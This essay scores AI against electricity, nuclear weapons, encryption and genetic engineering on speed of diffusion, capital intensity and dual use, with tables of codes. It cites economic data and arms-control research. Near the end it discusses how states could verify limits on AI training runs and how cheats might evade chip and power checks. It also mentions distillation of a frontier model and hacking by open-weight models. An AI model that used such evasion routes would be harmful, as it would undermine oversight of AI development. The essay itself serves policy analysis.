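Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow measures are the ones that matter. Their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates invention (new AI methods) from innovation (products that use those methods). It defines adoption as one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion as the wider social process through which use grows. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and list a separate measure and obstacles for each stage.

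| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products must work reliably, which is harder than working once |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
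| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

They argue that a breakthrough at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next. A better model still has to become a product, and developers often learn what the product needs only by putting it to use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in one industry after another.

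AI spreads most slowly in safety-critical uses. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also describe a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to wait, and regulators often require them to.

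Outside such areas, the limit is how fast people and organisations change their habits. The essay's example is the electrification of factories, which had to change their hiring and training as well as their buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on a given day. They concede that instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

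The essay cites an outdated estimate that people used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours in August 2024. The later survey series starts at 4.1 percent for about the same time and has since risen by half. This weakens the essay's case but doesn't overturn it, because the share of work hours is still small.

### Could AI spread faster than its precedents?

Critics reply that software reaches its users at once. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, argues that social media, search and smartphones are better comparisons than the personal computer, and that they spread within years. It also objects that surveys of adults miss AI that companies build into their own systems. This second objection matters because an agent that works overnight without supervision may add little or nothing to the hours that workers report, so the 6.3 percent may understate how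 much work AI does. The comparison with social media is less convincing for productivity, because people could join Facebook without their employers reorganising anything.

AI might also do some of the work of getting itself adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people still had to write the ordinary code around models, even as the models improved. But according to the same response, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now writes about 90 percent of its own code. This changes the innovation stage, and products should arrive sooner. An agent can also connect old databases or write training materials, but it can't approve its own use in a hospital.

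Surveys don't yet show this speeding up adoption across the economy. The share of workers using generative AI in a given week rose by 8.9 percentage points in the year to November 2025 and by 4 points in the following half-year, a slightly slower pace. But yes-or-no questions would miss a small group of workers who use far more AI than before, and Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas such as software engineering could matter a great deal.

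The strongest objection to the argument for slow diffusion is that an AI company can use a better coding model the day it builds it, without having to persuade hospitals or change laws. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already happening. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the normal-technology view with AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges inside a research laboratory in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that obstacles outside the laboratory would still limit what a self-improving system could build and do, though they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. Their argument is much stronger as a forecast of economic change than as a forecast of when very capable systems will exist.

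The productivity evidence so far fits gradual change. Workers' estimates of the time AI saves them rose from 1.6 percent of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later. If they spent all the saved time on equally useful work, AI added about half a percentage point to productivity growth over the year. But they may not have spent all of it working, and people are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help. Tsipursky credits AI with part of the recent rise in American output, which came with little extra hiring, but other causes could produce the same pattern. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence linking AI adoption in an industry to changes in employment there. The economist Jason Furman, who separately estimates what data-centre construction adds to GDP, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that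 the signs of productivity gains were "debatable and not large".

Still, ChatGPT is only four years old, and electricity's effect would also have been undetectable in the productivity figures four years after Edison built his stations. The lack of a large effect today rules out an immediate economic transformation, but forecasters can't use it to determine whether one will come in ten years or forty.

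### Codes for speed of diffusion

A coder can fill in the scale between its anchors by counting the years from a technology's first commercial product to routine use by most of its likely users. A technology that takes about ten years or less scores a 4, ten to twenty years a 3, twenty to forty years a 2, and longer than that a 1. A technology that only a handful of actors have after several decades scores a 0.

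| Technology | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 4 | Everyday use in rich countries about ten years after privatisation |
| Electricity | 2 | About 38 years to supply half of American factory power |
| Genetic engineering | 2 | Engineered insulin went on sale in the early 1980s, but engineered drugs and crops took decades to become routine |
| Encryption | 2 | Web browsers offered it from the mid-1990s, but most web traffic stayed unencrypted until the 2010s |
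| Nuclear weapons | 0 | Ten states in about eighty years |
| AI | 2 to 4 | 4 by users, 3 by hours at the present growth rate, 2 by hours at the present yearly increase |

The codes for genetic engineering and encryption are based on rough dates, and another coder could reasonably move either by a point. The best single code for AI is 3, because diffusion means wide and intensive use, and AI is so far used widely but not intensively. Forecasters of misuse have good reason to use 4, the same code as the internet's. Forecasters of economic growth should try both 3 and 2, which is electricity's code.

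## Scoring capital intensity

ChatGPT spread quickly partly because it was free to try, but only a few companies could have afforded to build it. Anyone scoring AI who asks only whether it is expensive will get contradictory answers, as Allen and Chan did when they rated its cost "diverse, but potentially low".

### Four costs

Capital intensity covers at least four costs, and AI gets a different code on most of them.

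- Reaching the frontier first means paying for research, failed experiments, the final training run and the computers that serve customers.
- Matching the frontier later means training a model about as good as one that already exists.
- Running a copy means downloading a finished model and supplying the hardware and electricity.
- Building the supporting industry means paying for the chip factories, data centres and power lines that developers share.

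The cost of being first has risen fastest. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Part of that money goes to serving customers, who also help pay for the research. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, despite revenue of $17 billion.

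A single training run costs far less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Such estimates normally count only the wear on the hardware and the energy used during the run. A newcomer would also have to buy or rent the whole cluster of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front.

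The final training run can also get cheaper while frontier development as a whole gets more expensive, so a coder who follows only the final run would miss the increase. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more in total once experiments are included. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research computing would nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

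### From the Manhattan Project to the data centres

The usual yardsticks for an expensive technology are two American government programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and that of Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, at $98 billion. American prices are now roughly 1.5 times their 2008 level, so in today's money:

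Manhattan Project: $22 billion × 1.5 ≈ $33 billion

Apollo: $98 billion × 1.5 ≈ $147 billion

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American investment in data centres, including the computers and communications equipment inside them, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. This implies a GDP of about $33.6 trillion (840 billion / 0.025), which is also used to calculate the shares for the other 2026 figures below. For example, Anthropic's $40 billion of computing is 40 / 33,600 ≈ 0.12 percent of GDP. The total for data centres is a projection by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*.

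The chip factory in the table is one of three that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned in Arizona. In 2024 the US Commerce Department put the cost of all three at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The first took about four years to reach production, so building a factory costs about $5.5 billion a year on average.

| Case | Total cost in today's dollars | Peak annual cost as a share of US GDP | Duration | Who pays |
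|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $33 billion | 0.4 percent | 5 years | US government |
| Apollo | $147 billion | 0.4 percent | 14 years | US government |
| Leading chip factory | About $22 billion | About 0.02 percent (average year) | About 4 years | TSMC, with a federal grant for about a tenth |
| Frontier training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 0.001 to 0.003 percent | A few months | One AI company |
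| One frontier developer's computing | $40 billion a year | 0.12 percent | Continuing | Anthropic's customers and investors |
| All US data-centre investment | $10.3 trillion (projected) | 2.5 percent so far | 2025 to 2032 | Technology companies, lenders and other investors |

The dollar totals are uncertain. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, nearly twice the figure above for the whole programme. Some of the gap comes from what he counts. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier finds $20.6 billion of direct spending in the dollars of the time, or $25.8 billion including facilities, operations and the tracking network. The Congressional Research Service's total is $19.4 billion.

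The inflation adjustment matters more. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts $3.8 billion for one spacecraft into about $47 billion, a multiple of about twelve, while the calculation above uses a multiple of less than eight. Shares of GDP avoid the problem because they divide each year's spending by that year's GDP.

Early estimates of a project's cost can also be badly wrong. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, a fifteenth of what the government eventually spent. A coder in 1942 who trusted it would have scored the bomb as far cheaper than it was.

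### Matching an industry with an industry

Data-centre investment is about six times as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project was at its peak (2.5% against 0.4%), but this ratio compares an industry with a single project. The Manhattan Project had one customer and one goal, a working bomb. Data-centre investment is the combined spending of many companies, often competitors, and some of their sites serve online shops and office software as well as AI.

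There are two ways to match the units. A forecaster can compare the Manhattan Project with one frontier developer, in which case Anthropic's computing takes less than a third of the earlier project's share of GDP. Or the forecaster can compare the data centres with other national building booms. In a March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh gives these averages:

| Boom in the United States | Period | Average annual investment as a share of GDP |
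|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865 to 1890 | 2.4 percent |
| Electrification | 1905 to 1925 | 1.1 percent |
| Interstate highways | 1956 to 1973 | 1.6 percent |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996 to 2003 | 0.8 percent |
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025 to 2032 | 2.8 percent |

Railways are the closest match in size. The September version raises the AI projection to 3.63 percent, which would put it well ahead of all four. It also changes railways to 2.24 percent, over a slightly shorter period, and telecoms to 1.10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). A historical figure that rises by more than a third in six months is a rough estimate, and Van Nieuwerburgh has said he assembled the historical figures on different bases.

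One of those differences could reverse the ranking. The railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while the AI figure includes the chips and other computing equipment. In Van Nieuwerburgh's costing of a typical 200-megawatt campus, that equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion total. Removing the same proportion from the national projection would leave:

3.63 percent × (2.6 / 8.2) ≈ 1.2 percent

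On this narrower basis, AI's buildings and power supply would cost about half as much, relative to the economy, as the railways' track and stations did. The analogy between chips and locomotives is imperfect, but a fair comparison has to include both or neither. Chips lose their value sooner than most railway equipment did, so data centre owners will have to spend much of the money again within a few years.

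The historical averages describe money that investors actually spent, whereas most of the AI boom is still a projection. The projection assumes that companies will finish about 183 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032 and another 117 gigawatts later, and that they will never complete the remaining 227 gigawatts, or 43 percent of the total.

### Furman's estimate

Furman estimated in November 2026 that data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. This figure measures what the spending adds to output, not the amount spent, so it does not show that AI is about as capital-intensive as the Manhattan Project. Furman used the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model to compare the actual economy with one in which investment in data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that 75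 percent of the extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, leaving about 0.3 percent (1.3 × 0.25).

The stock-market boom that accompanied the construction brings the total effect to about 0.6 percent, because richer shareholders spend more. Furman cautions that this is only one model's estimate. A capital-intensity code should use what the buyers spend, since an imported chip costs them as much as a domestic one. Companies were building data centres long before ChatGPT, so the 1.3 percent is probably a better guide to AI's share than the full 2.5 percent, and it is still about three times the Manhattan Project's peak.

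Who pays also affects how long the spending can last. Congress financed the atomic bomb without most of its members knowing what it was, whereas AI companies have to persuade investors every year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in. A forecast that ever-larger computing budgets will produce very capable AI therefore depends on investors continuing to pay. So far they have, and Epoch AI concluded from an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

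### Horowitz on money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how widely a military innovation spreads depends on its financial intensity and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Financial intensity is the cost of an innovation relative to what an actor can pay, and it is lower if the underlying technology also has commercial buyers. The organisational changes are to training, careers and methods. Young organisations that experiment a lot find them easier to make than old ones with a fixed idea of their main task.

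His cases show why cost alone is a poor guide to who will adopt a technology. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but relatively little reorganisation, so a state that can pay for them can usually adopt them. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it spread mostly among newer militant groups. Older ones such as the Provisional IRA had the money and the explosives but had built their organisations around other methods.

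Horowitz's theory gives different forecasts for AI depending on who adopts it. A government that wants its own frontier model faces a very high financial cost. An army that licenses somebody else's model faces a modest cost, but it still has to retrain officers and decide which orders a machine may help to write, much as navies had to reorganise around radio. A small criminal group with a downloaded model has little to pay and little to reorganise, so the theory predicts that AI will spread fastest among such groups. A forecaster of misuse should worry about this combination of low cost and little reorganisation even if armies and hospitals adopt AI slowly.

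The theory rests on four main cases, all military, so it is better at ranking actors than at estimating when adoption happens. It also raises a problem for the codebook, because none of the six attributes covers organisational change. Capital intensity means money and equipment, so retraining belongs under speed of diffusion, where it already shows up as delay. A coder who also raised the capital code for retraining would count the same obstacle twice.

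### How far behind are the followers?

One reason to give advanced AI a high code is that few companies are at the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that a handful of firms dominate training in the United States. Their sites are hard to hide because a 200-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American households and needs its own substations. Potential rivals also earn less. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On this evidence alone, advanced AI would spread slowly, and governments would know where to look for it.

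Followers have nevertheless stayed close while spending much less. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings to study two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, which is 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. Z.ai's figure leaves out hardware it owns, and both companies have probably increased their budgets since. Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, which led the open-weight models in hacking in October.

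A follower can save money by skipping experiments that the leader has already paid for. It can read published research, or just learn that something is possible. It can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

If followers save mainly on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Only MiniMax's share is much higher than OpenAI's, and most of that gap disappears if its video models are left out of the training total. Denain and Wu rightly treat three companies as too few to settle the question.

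The shares also give a rough cost for the final runs themselves:

MiniMax: $141 million × 0.226 ≈ $32 million

Z.ai: $216 million × 0.123 ≈ $27 million

OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost at least fifteen times what either follower spent. Better algorithms explain some of this difference. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If all of that gain applied to training, OpenAI's runs would have cost a third as much a year later, still at least five times what either follower spent. The followers' models were probably smaller and weaker, and the followers may also have borrowed from the leaders, but the spending figures can't separate these two explanations.

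The cost of using AI is falling even faster. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the price of a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter, which makes it about thirteen times lower after a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). Electricity, computing and DNA sequencing never got cheaper that fast. If hacking followed the same trend, then a year later one of GLM-5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox would cost less than $80, though none of Roodman's benchmarks tests hacking.

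Cheap models do not necessarily replace expensive ones. According to Carollo and colleagues, fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who used AI in March 2026 used open-source models, although these models' share has risen sharply on some low-cost platforms popular with heavy users. Economic forecasters therefore have reason to keep tracking the frontier companies. The low share of consumers does little to reduce concern about misuse, because a few users are enough to cause harm.

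A lag of a few months is unusually short. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States did. AI followers spend less partly because they can copy work that the frontier companies paid for. If those companies stopped spending, or managed to prevent distillation, followers would have less to copy and might have to pay for more of the experiments themselves.

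Which code matters more depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead or from reaching a fixed level of ability. A country that wants a lasting military lead has to keep paying the frontier price. If a model above some threshold can help a small group kill thousands of people, the frontier price delays that group only until an open-weight model crosses that threshold.

### Codes for capital intensity

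The anchors for 0 and 4 describe what a newcomer must spend to get its own working version of a technology, so scores 1 to 3 can use the same measure. A technology scores 0 if an individual can afford it, 1 if it takes a laboratory or small firm, 2 if it takes a company able to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, 3 if it takes billions, and 4 if it takes tens of billions or a national programme.

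| Technology | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | The first bomb took a national programme costing about $33 billion in today's money |
| Electricity | 3 | A city's power stations and lines cost billions, though a single generator is cheap |
| Internet | 2 | The networks were expensive, but early users could connect over existing telephone lines |
| Genetic engineering | 1 | A university laboratory can splice DNA, though developing a drug costs far more |
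| Encryption | 0 | One programmer can write it, and copies are free |
| AI | 0 to 4 | 4 to reach the frontier first, 2 to match it later, 0 to run a copy |

The middle codes are rough. A coder who gave more weight to the telecoms boom could raise the internet to 3, and one who scored approved medicines instead of laboratory work could raise genetic engineering to 2 or 3. AI's supporting industry would also score 4, but no newcomer has to build all of it.

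A range from 0 to 4 covers the whole scale, so a forecaster can't use it to identify the historical technology most similar to AI until they choose which cost to score. The right code is 4 for forecasting when the first system with a given ability will appear, 2 for forecasting how many developers will be able to train one soon afterwards, and 0 for forecasting misuse of models that people can already download. The 2 is the midpoint of the range, but it also represents a real cost, roughly what MiniMax and Z.ai spent.

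## Scoring dual use

Governments worry about a technology that anyone can afford mainly when people can also use it for military or criminal purposes. Scoring dual use as yes or no does little to identify such technologies, because almost every technology gets a yes. Armies drive lorries, farmers have cleared land with high explosives, and nuclear bombs use the same materials as some reactors. Vermeer gives a yes to nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and electricity would have to get one too if it were added to the table.

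### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes dual use along two dimensions instead of with a single yes. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

| Dimension | Attribute | What the coder asks |
|---|---|---|
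| Distinguishability | Physical properties | Do the military and civilian versions look different? |
| Distinguishability | Development process | Does the military version need different equipment or methods? |
| Distinguishability | Deployment | Do armed forces use it in visibly different ways? |
| Distinguishability | Conversion speed | How quickly could someone turn the civilian version into a weapon? |
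| Integration | Pervasiveness | How many military and civilian tasks use it? |
| Integration | Marginal cost | How cheap is one more unit, and does the technology lead to other uses? |

Battleships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships, which have no heavy guns or armour, but military and civilian machine tools are much harder to tell apart. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate machinery for making weapons from ordinary machinery, and one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

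Under the codebook, the coder defines the technology, traces its history, codes it as high or low on each attribute, and records any attempt at arms control. Integration is coded separately for military and civilian use. No formula combines the attributes, so the coder has to judge which ones matter most. The coder then checks whether defining the technology differently would change the result.

Vaynman and Volpe code a technology again whenever its character changes, so the 24 technologies in their dataset produce 29 cases. Drones, for example, were almost entirely military until 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Vaynman and Volpe code them as easy to distinguish before that year and hard afterwards.

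### Which combinations permit arms control

Vaynman and Volpe built the dataset to explain why states can agree to limit some weapons and not others. Inspectors need close access to a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is in use everywhere, that access also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Agreement is hardest when both conditions hold.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
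|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements with little or no inspection (16 cases, including warships) |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrow agreements, often with intrusive inspection (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (5 cases, including cyber weapons) |

Long-range missiles show how a change in the codes can make a treaty possible. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze and wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the two kinds of rocket used similar launch pads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s its missiles were no less destructive, but it was putting them in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and stayed above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

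The pattern is weaker than the table suggests. Three of the six cases in the bottom-left box produced no agreement. One of the five cases in the dead zone is motor vehicles, which Vaynman and Volpe count as strong support for their theory because no treaty has ever limited them. But governments had little reason to want such a treaty, so its absence is weak evidence that dual use prevented one.

### Chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber technology

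All four of these technologies are hard to distinguish, so integration has to explain why their treaties differ.

| Technology and period | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Low | Low | Low | 1968 treaty with inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | Low | Low | High | Convention of the early 1990s with intrusive inspections |
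| Biotechnology, 1915–1953 | Low | Low | Low | 1925 ban on use, with no inspections |
| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Low | Low | High | 1972 ban on weapons, with no inspections |
| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | Low | High | High | No arms control agreement |

The nuclear row covers the production of bomb material as well as the bomb itself. Klyman and Piliero treat plutonium reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that energy programmes use it to manage waste and to fuel some reactors. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from an ostensibly civilian reactor. States still accepted inspections, because an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces or industry.

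Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have the same codes, but only the chemical treaty has inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to which secrets mattered most in each negotiation. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and already used to domestic inspectors, and the treaty let countries lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Biotechnology firms were still making valuable discoveries and fought to protect them.

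This is a convincing history but a poor forecasting rule, because the tie-breaker comes from studying the negotiations afterwards. A codebook for AI would need to score commercial secrecy in advance. AI developers look more like biotechnology firms in their secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest.

### The disputed code for genetic engineering

Biotechnology also has the most direct conflict between published codes. Vaynman and Volpe find its military and civilian uses hard to tell apart throughout the past century, while Vermeer's table gives genetic engineering a "No" for dual use. His footnote limits that "No" to policy around the 1975 Asilomar conference, but elsewhere he writes, without limiting the claim to any period, that recombinant DNA technology (the gene splicing discussed at Asilomar) is not dual-use.

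The "No" is doubtful even for 1975. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes a meeting of some 150 people who were terrified of creating diseases by accident. The organisers had kept deliberate use off the agenda. In Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright argues that they had to exclude military applications because the meeting was meant to support voluntary safety rules that the main American funder had already decided to develop.

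The Asilomar organisers said they left biological weapons off the agenda because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered them, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union had signed the convention but was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. Its scientists at Asilomar hid their links to the programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

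A coder limited to what the public knew in 1975 could not have counted the Soviet programme. But the convention was public, and governments had signed it because they knew biology had military uses. The "No" therefore describes what the delegates agreed to discuss rather than the technique, which should have been scored "Yes".

Vermeer has a reasonable defence, since his subject is how people govern technologies. He thinks Asilomar succeeded partly because the scientists kept to a narrow set of technical and safety questions, and someone designing a conference on AI could learn from that. A forecaster using the table to find AI's closest match needs to know what the technology could do, and for that purpose the code should be yes. All four technologies in the table would then be coded yes for dual use, so the row would no longer help to tell them apart.

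### Applying the codebook to cryptography and AI

Vaynman and Volpe's dataset excludes anything that can't be a weapon or a weapon platform by itself. This rules out components, enabling technologies such as electricity, support technologies such as cryptography, and means of production. General-purpose AI that improves many other systems would probably be excluded as an enabling technology. The dataset includes hacking tools but not computing in general, so an AI tool built to break into networks would count as a cyber weapon.

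They quickly code twelve excluded examples. All twelve score high on integration, and ten score low on distinguishability, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers. AI runs on semiconductors and high-performance computers and resembles electricity in its breadth, so it would probably get the same two scores, which would put it in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe warn against reading much into the excluded examples. States never seriously tried to limit electricity, because they gained more from using it than they could have from mutual restraint. Its history therefore can't show that limits on AI would fail. Cyber weapons are a better test because some governments did want limits. Russia repeatedly proposed cyberspace disarmament treaties at the United Nations, and the United States opposed them.

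Applying the codebook to the two missing technologies gives the following codes. Cryptography needs separate codes for two periods because Vermeer reports that it had no meaningful commercial use before the 1970s.

| Attribute | Cryptography before the 1970s | Cryptography since the 1970s | General-purpose AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Government equipment | The same algorithms for banks and armies | The same model for offices and armies |
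| Development process | Inside government | Universities and firms as well | AI companies, with defence contractors adapting their models |
| Deployment | Military and diplomatic messages | Almost all digital communication | Shared data centres and private computers |
| Conversion speed | Little civilian use to convert | Immediate | Often fast, since one model can do many tasks |
| **Distinguishability** | High | Low | Low |
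| **Military integration** | High | High | Rising |
| **Civilian integration** | Low | High | High |

The way researchers define military AI supports the low code for distinguishability. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) define it as AI that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition depends entirely on who develops or uses the system, so an inspector could not apply it by examining the software alone. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a Cold War treaty under which inspectors used neutron measurements, which have no equivalent for AI models, to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same.

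Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail because of these problems. They suggest that states try to agree on behaviour instead, for example by promising not to use AI in certain kinds of attack. But other states would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

### Is AI as hard to control as encryption?

People who doubt that governments can control AI often point to encryption. For about two decades the United States classed encryption products as munitions. Companies needed an exemption to export strong versions, which they could get by, for instance, reserving a decryption key for authorised requests. The rules probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but Vermeer finds that motivated users got it anyway. American software firms lost sales, and the weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding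 in 2023. These were one government's export rules, so they don't show whether an agreement between states would have worked better.

Model weights are also files that people can copy, and Vermeer advises against any policy that depends heavily on stopping their distribution. But unlike writing encryption software, developing frontier AI requires a building full of specialised chips. Governments can find such buildings, count the chips and measure the power they draw.

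In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states might use this. They propose six largely independent kinds of check: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The checks have to establish both that countries use their declared data centres as they claim and that they have no hidden ones.

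Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. In an invented example, three independent checks each have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, and a 20 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run in a declared one:

chance of finding the hidden data centre = 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88 percent

chance of catching the run in the declared one = 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

A government that wanted to cheat would use the declared data centre, so the whole system is only about 49 percent effective. Baker and colleagues also argue that the weakest part of any scheme limits the whole. They think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that cheats could probably get round the checks on chips until engineers solve several open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though they depend on how many people know about the cheating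 and how loyal those people are.

The larger difficulty is that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether the chips inside are training a customer-service chatbot or a military planner. Semiconductors can therefore be easy to count and still get a low code for distinguishability. Counting chips does little for an agreement that bans military AI but allows civilian AI. It works much better for an agreement that covers every large training run, because inspectors then have to measure the size of the run and can ignore its purpose.

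*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement of this kind, in which the United States and China would have to declare training runs above a set amount of computing. Besides the size of a run, inspectors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its security services. Better analysis software lets inspectors detect more cheating from the same data, but also infer more secrets. A government that fears spying will then hand over less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand extra access.

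How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Data centre builders can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres separate from other computing and from sensitive military sites, and rates the separation from other computing as highly feasible within one or two years. Power measurements are much more informative when only AI is using the power, and inspectors wouldn't need to enter military bases, where they could learn secrets. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this separation would lower the data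 centres' integration. The codes they assign partly reflect how people have chosen to build a technology, so a code can change if people build it differently.

A firmer limit of counting chips is that it can miss small jobs. Baker and colleagues cover only work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months, because checking smaller jobs could mean intruding on people's home computers. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even at a small scale. Daley adds that more efficient algorithms can let a run below the threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch. He also warns that inspectors provide "information, not a warning" if they detect a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model.

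The comparison with encryption therefore fails for building a frontier model but mostly holds for a model that anyone can download. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, controls on chips delay misuse more reliably than they prevent it. The delay is still valuable if governments use it to repair software or prepare other defences, and they never had a comparable delay with encryption.

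### Codes for dual use

Nuclear weapons and encryption are at the two ends of the 0-to-4 scale. Vaynman and Volpe's dimensions, distinguishability and integration, can be used to set the scores in between, with equal weight given to each. A technology gets two points if its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. For integration, it gets one point if the armed forces use it widely and another if the civilian economy does.

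| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Low | High | High | 4 |
| Internet | Low | High | High | 4 |
| Encryption | Low | High | High | 4 |
| Genetic engineering | Low | Low | High | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Low | 0 |
| AI | Low | Low to high | High | 3 to 4 |

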